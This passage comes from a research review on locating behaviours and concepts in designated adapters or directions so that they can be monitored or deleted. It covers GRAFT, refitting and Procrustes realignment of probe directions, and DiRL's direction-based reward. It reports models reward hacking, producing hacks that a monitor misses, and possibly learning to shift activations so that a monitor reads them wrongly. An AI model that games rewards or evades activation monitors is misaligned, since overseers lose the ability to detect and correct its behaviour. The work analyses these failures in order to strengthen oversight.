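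This is the clearest case in which a deliberately placed behaviour was in its assigned parameters when reinforcement learning ended. But the routing stayed on throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether the behaviour would have stayed there without it. The researchers also didn't continue training after the deletion. Further training might have taught the model to hack again if the reward was still flawed.

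It is also unclear why the retain adapter learned so little from hacks the monitor missed. In the number puzzle, training may not have pushed the model to discover them, because the detectable hack already earned the full reward. That can't explain the results of some smaller experiments, where the model kept producing undetected hacks during training. Absorption might explain them, but the evidence for it is weak, because gradient sizes did not separate the two adapters as clearly as they had separated the designated parameters in Shilov and colleagues' language experiment.

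GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than penalising flagged answers. Useful skills can end up in the forget adapter and disappear with it, and if the model starts to produce only hacks, there is no good behaviour left to reinforce. Without separate training of the retain adapter, performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two of six toy environments.

In GRAFT, reinforcement learning improved the puzzle score even though the base was frozen and only the new neurons could change. By contrast, Morrison and colleagues' maths model made no progress under a similar restriction. The results may differ because Ward and colleagues' model, which had already gone through SFT for the puzzle, had less left to learn.

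Late placement is less useful for knowledge from pretraining, such as virology, because that knowledge is already spread through the base model. A new adapter could collect what the model later learns about viruses, but deleting the adapter would leave the older knowledge in the base model. Fraser's plan to add anchors to an existing model by fine-tuning might avoid this problem, if it can move existing representations to the anchors. A developer could then add the anchors after all other training.

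### Refitting and realigning

If a developer lets the concept move, the most direct way to find it again is to recompute its direction after each stage of training. This requires labelled texts with and without the concept, but the developer can reuse them because only the activations change.

It is hard to choose examples that differ only in the concept. Nabi first compared maths problems with factual questions and found that prompt length alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.994. A direction computed from those examples might have tracked length instead of reasoning. Pairing prompts of nearly equal length left only 20 examples. Nabi then combined four datasets, totalling more than 160,000 examples, and matched the lengths more loosely to obtain 400. Even in this set, a classifier that used only word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.991. Each refit risks finding the wrong direction,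 which choosing a location in advance was meant to avoid.

The developer can realign a concept's direction without concept labels by fitting a Procrustes rotation from the old activations to the new ones and applying it to the old direction. For example, if later training rotated the whole layer by 90° in its first two coordinates, every activation (a, b, c) would become (−b, a, c). The average sea text would move from (4, 1, 5) to (−1, 4, 5), and its score along the old direction, (0.6, 0, 0.8), would fall from 6.4 to 3.4. Applying the same rotation to the old direction gives (0, 0.6, 0.8). The text's score along this new direction is 2.4 + 4 = 6.4, the same as before training, so the old cut-off still works.

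Realigning the old direction with a fitted rotation requires a copy of the old model, or at least its stored activations, and a lot of text. A rotation of 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million free parameters, and determining it takes at least roughly 4,096 activations. These are easy to collect because every token provides one. The more serious limitation is that the best rotation reflects the layer as a whole. If only the sea concept's direction turned, the fitted rotation would hardly change the old direction, and the developer would look for the concept in the wrong place. Realignment could still provide a first estimate, which the developer could then check with a smaller labelled set.

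Duan's repaired monitors show that both approaches can work on emergent directions. Small corrections between stages kept Rule and colleagues' readouts accurate and might also be enough here, but they too need the right answer for each example. No one appears to have published a test of refitting or realigning a placed concept after later training.

Following a placed concept to its new direction would restore monitoring more fully than it would restore the ability to remove the concept. Suppose the anchored red in the colour autoencoder turned from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0). A monitor could use the new direction immediately. Deleting the first coordinate would no longer remove red completely, but a developer could remove the new direction from the weights instead. However, the repulsion terms had kept other colours away from the first coordinate only, so other colours might share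 the new direction, and removing it would then damage them. Refitting the direction would also miss a second copy of the concept in another layer unless the developer searched there.

Routed knowledge is even harder to follow. If knowledge of virology spread from its module into the core during fine-tuning, a probe might detect it there, but the developer could no longer remove it by switching off a separate set of parameters. The developer would have to place the knowledge again or use an ordinary unlearning method. Further training can quickly undo the effects of many such methods.

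### An old direction as a training signal

Some uses of a direction may still work even if the direction turns a lot. Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, use an emergent direction to guide reinforcement learning on maths. Before reinforcement learning starts, their method, DiRL, computes a final-layer direction that separates reasoning problems from questions that mainly require memory, and it never updates that direction.

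For each problem, the model writes several answers, and DiRL scores the average activation of each answer along the direction. Positive scores count as reasoning and the rest as memorisation. DiRL then estimates how different an answer's effect on the model would be from that of the reasoning answers, as a number ν between 0 and 1. The reward becomes

reward + λ₊ν for a reasoning answer, or reward − λ₋ν for a memorisation answer

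If both λs were 0.2, for example, a correct answer with ν = 1 would score 1.2 on the reasoning side and 0.8 on the memorisation side.

Xia and colleagues argue that the direction can stay fixed because the KL penalty preserves the overall geometry of the activations. The penalty does not guarantee this. Nabi's comparison tested the assumption on a different model, where a similar direction had turned by 63° on average. DiRL still worked well. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with it scored 83.0% on a standard set of maths problems, compared with 77.4% with ordinary GRPO and 79.3% with a similar method that rewarded different kinds of answers without using the direction.

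These results are compatible, and Nabi does not present the turn as a criticism of DiRL's usefulness. A direction that has turned by 63° still keeps about 45% of the original distance between the groups' averages, which may be enough to sort most answers correctly. DiRL also uses the direction only to adjust a reward that depends mainly on whether the answer is right, so sorting errors do limited harm. If a shift in the activations put every answer on the memorisation side, DiRL would have no reasoning answers to compare with, so it would set ν to zero and training would continue as ordinary GRPO. The same shift could cause a safety monitor to miss every harmful request.

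A developer could use a placed direction in the same way, but this might make it less reliable as a monitor. DiRL rewards the model for answers that score on one side of the direction, so the model could learn to shift its activations without reasoning any differently. The share of answers on the reasoning side rose during training, but that is partly what DiRL rewards. The gains in accuracy, including on problems with altered symbols, are better evidence that the model's reasoning improved. For a concept such as deception, there may be no equally reliable test of behaviour, so a developer would do better to keep the monitored direction out of the reward.
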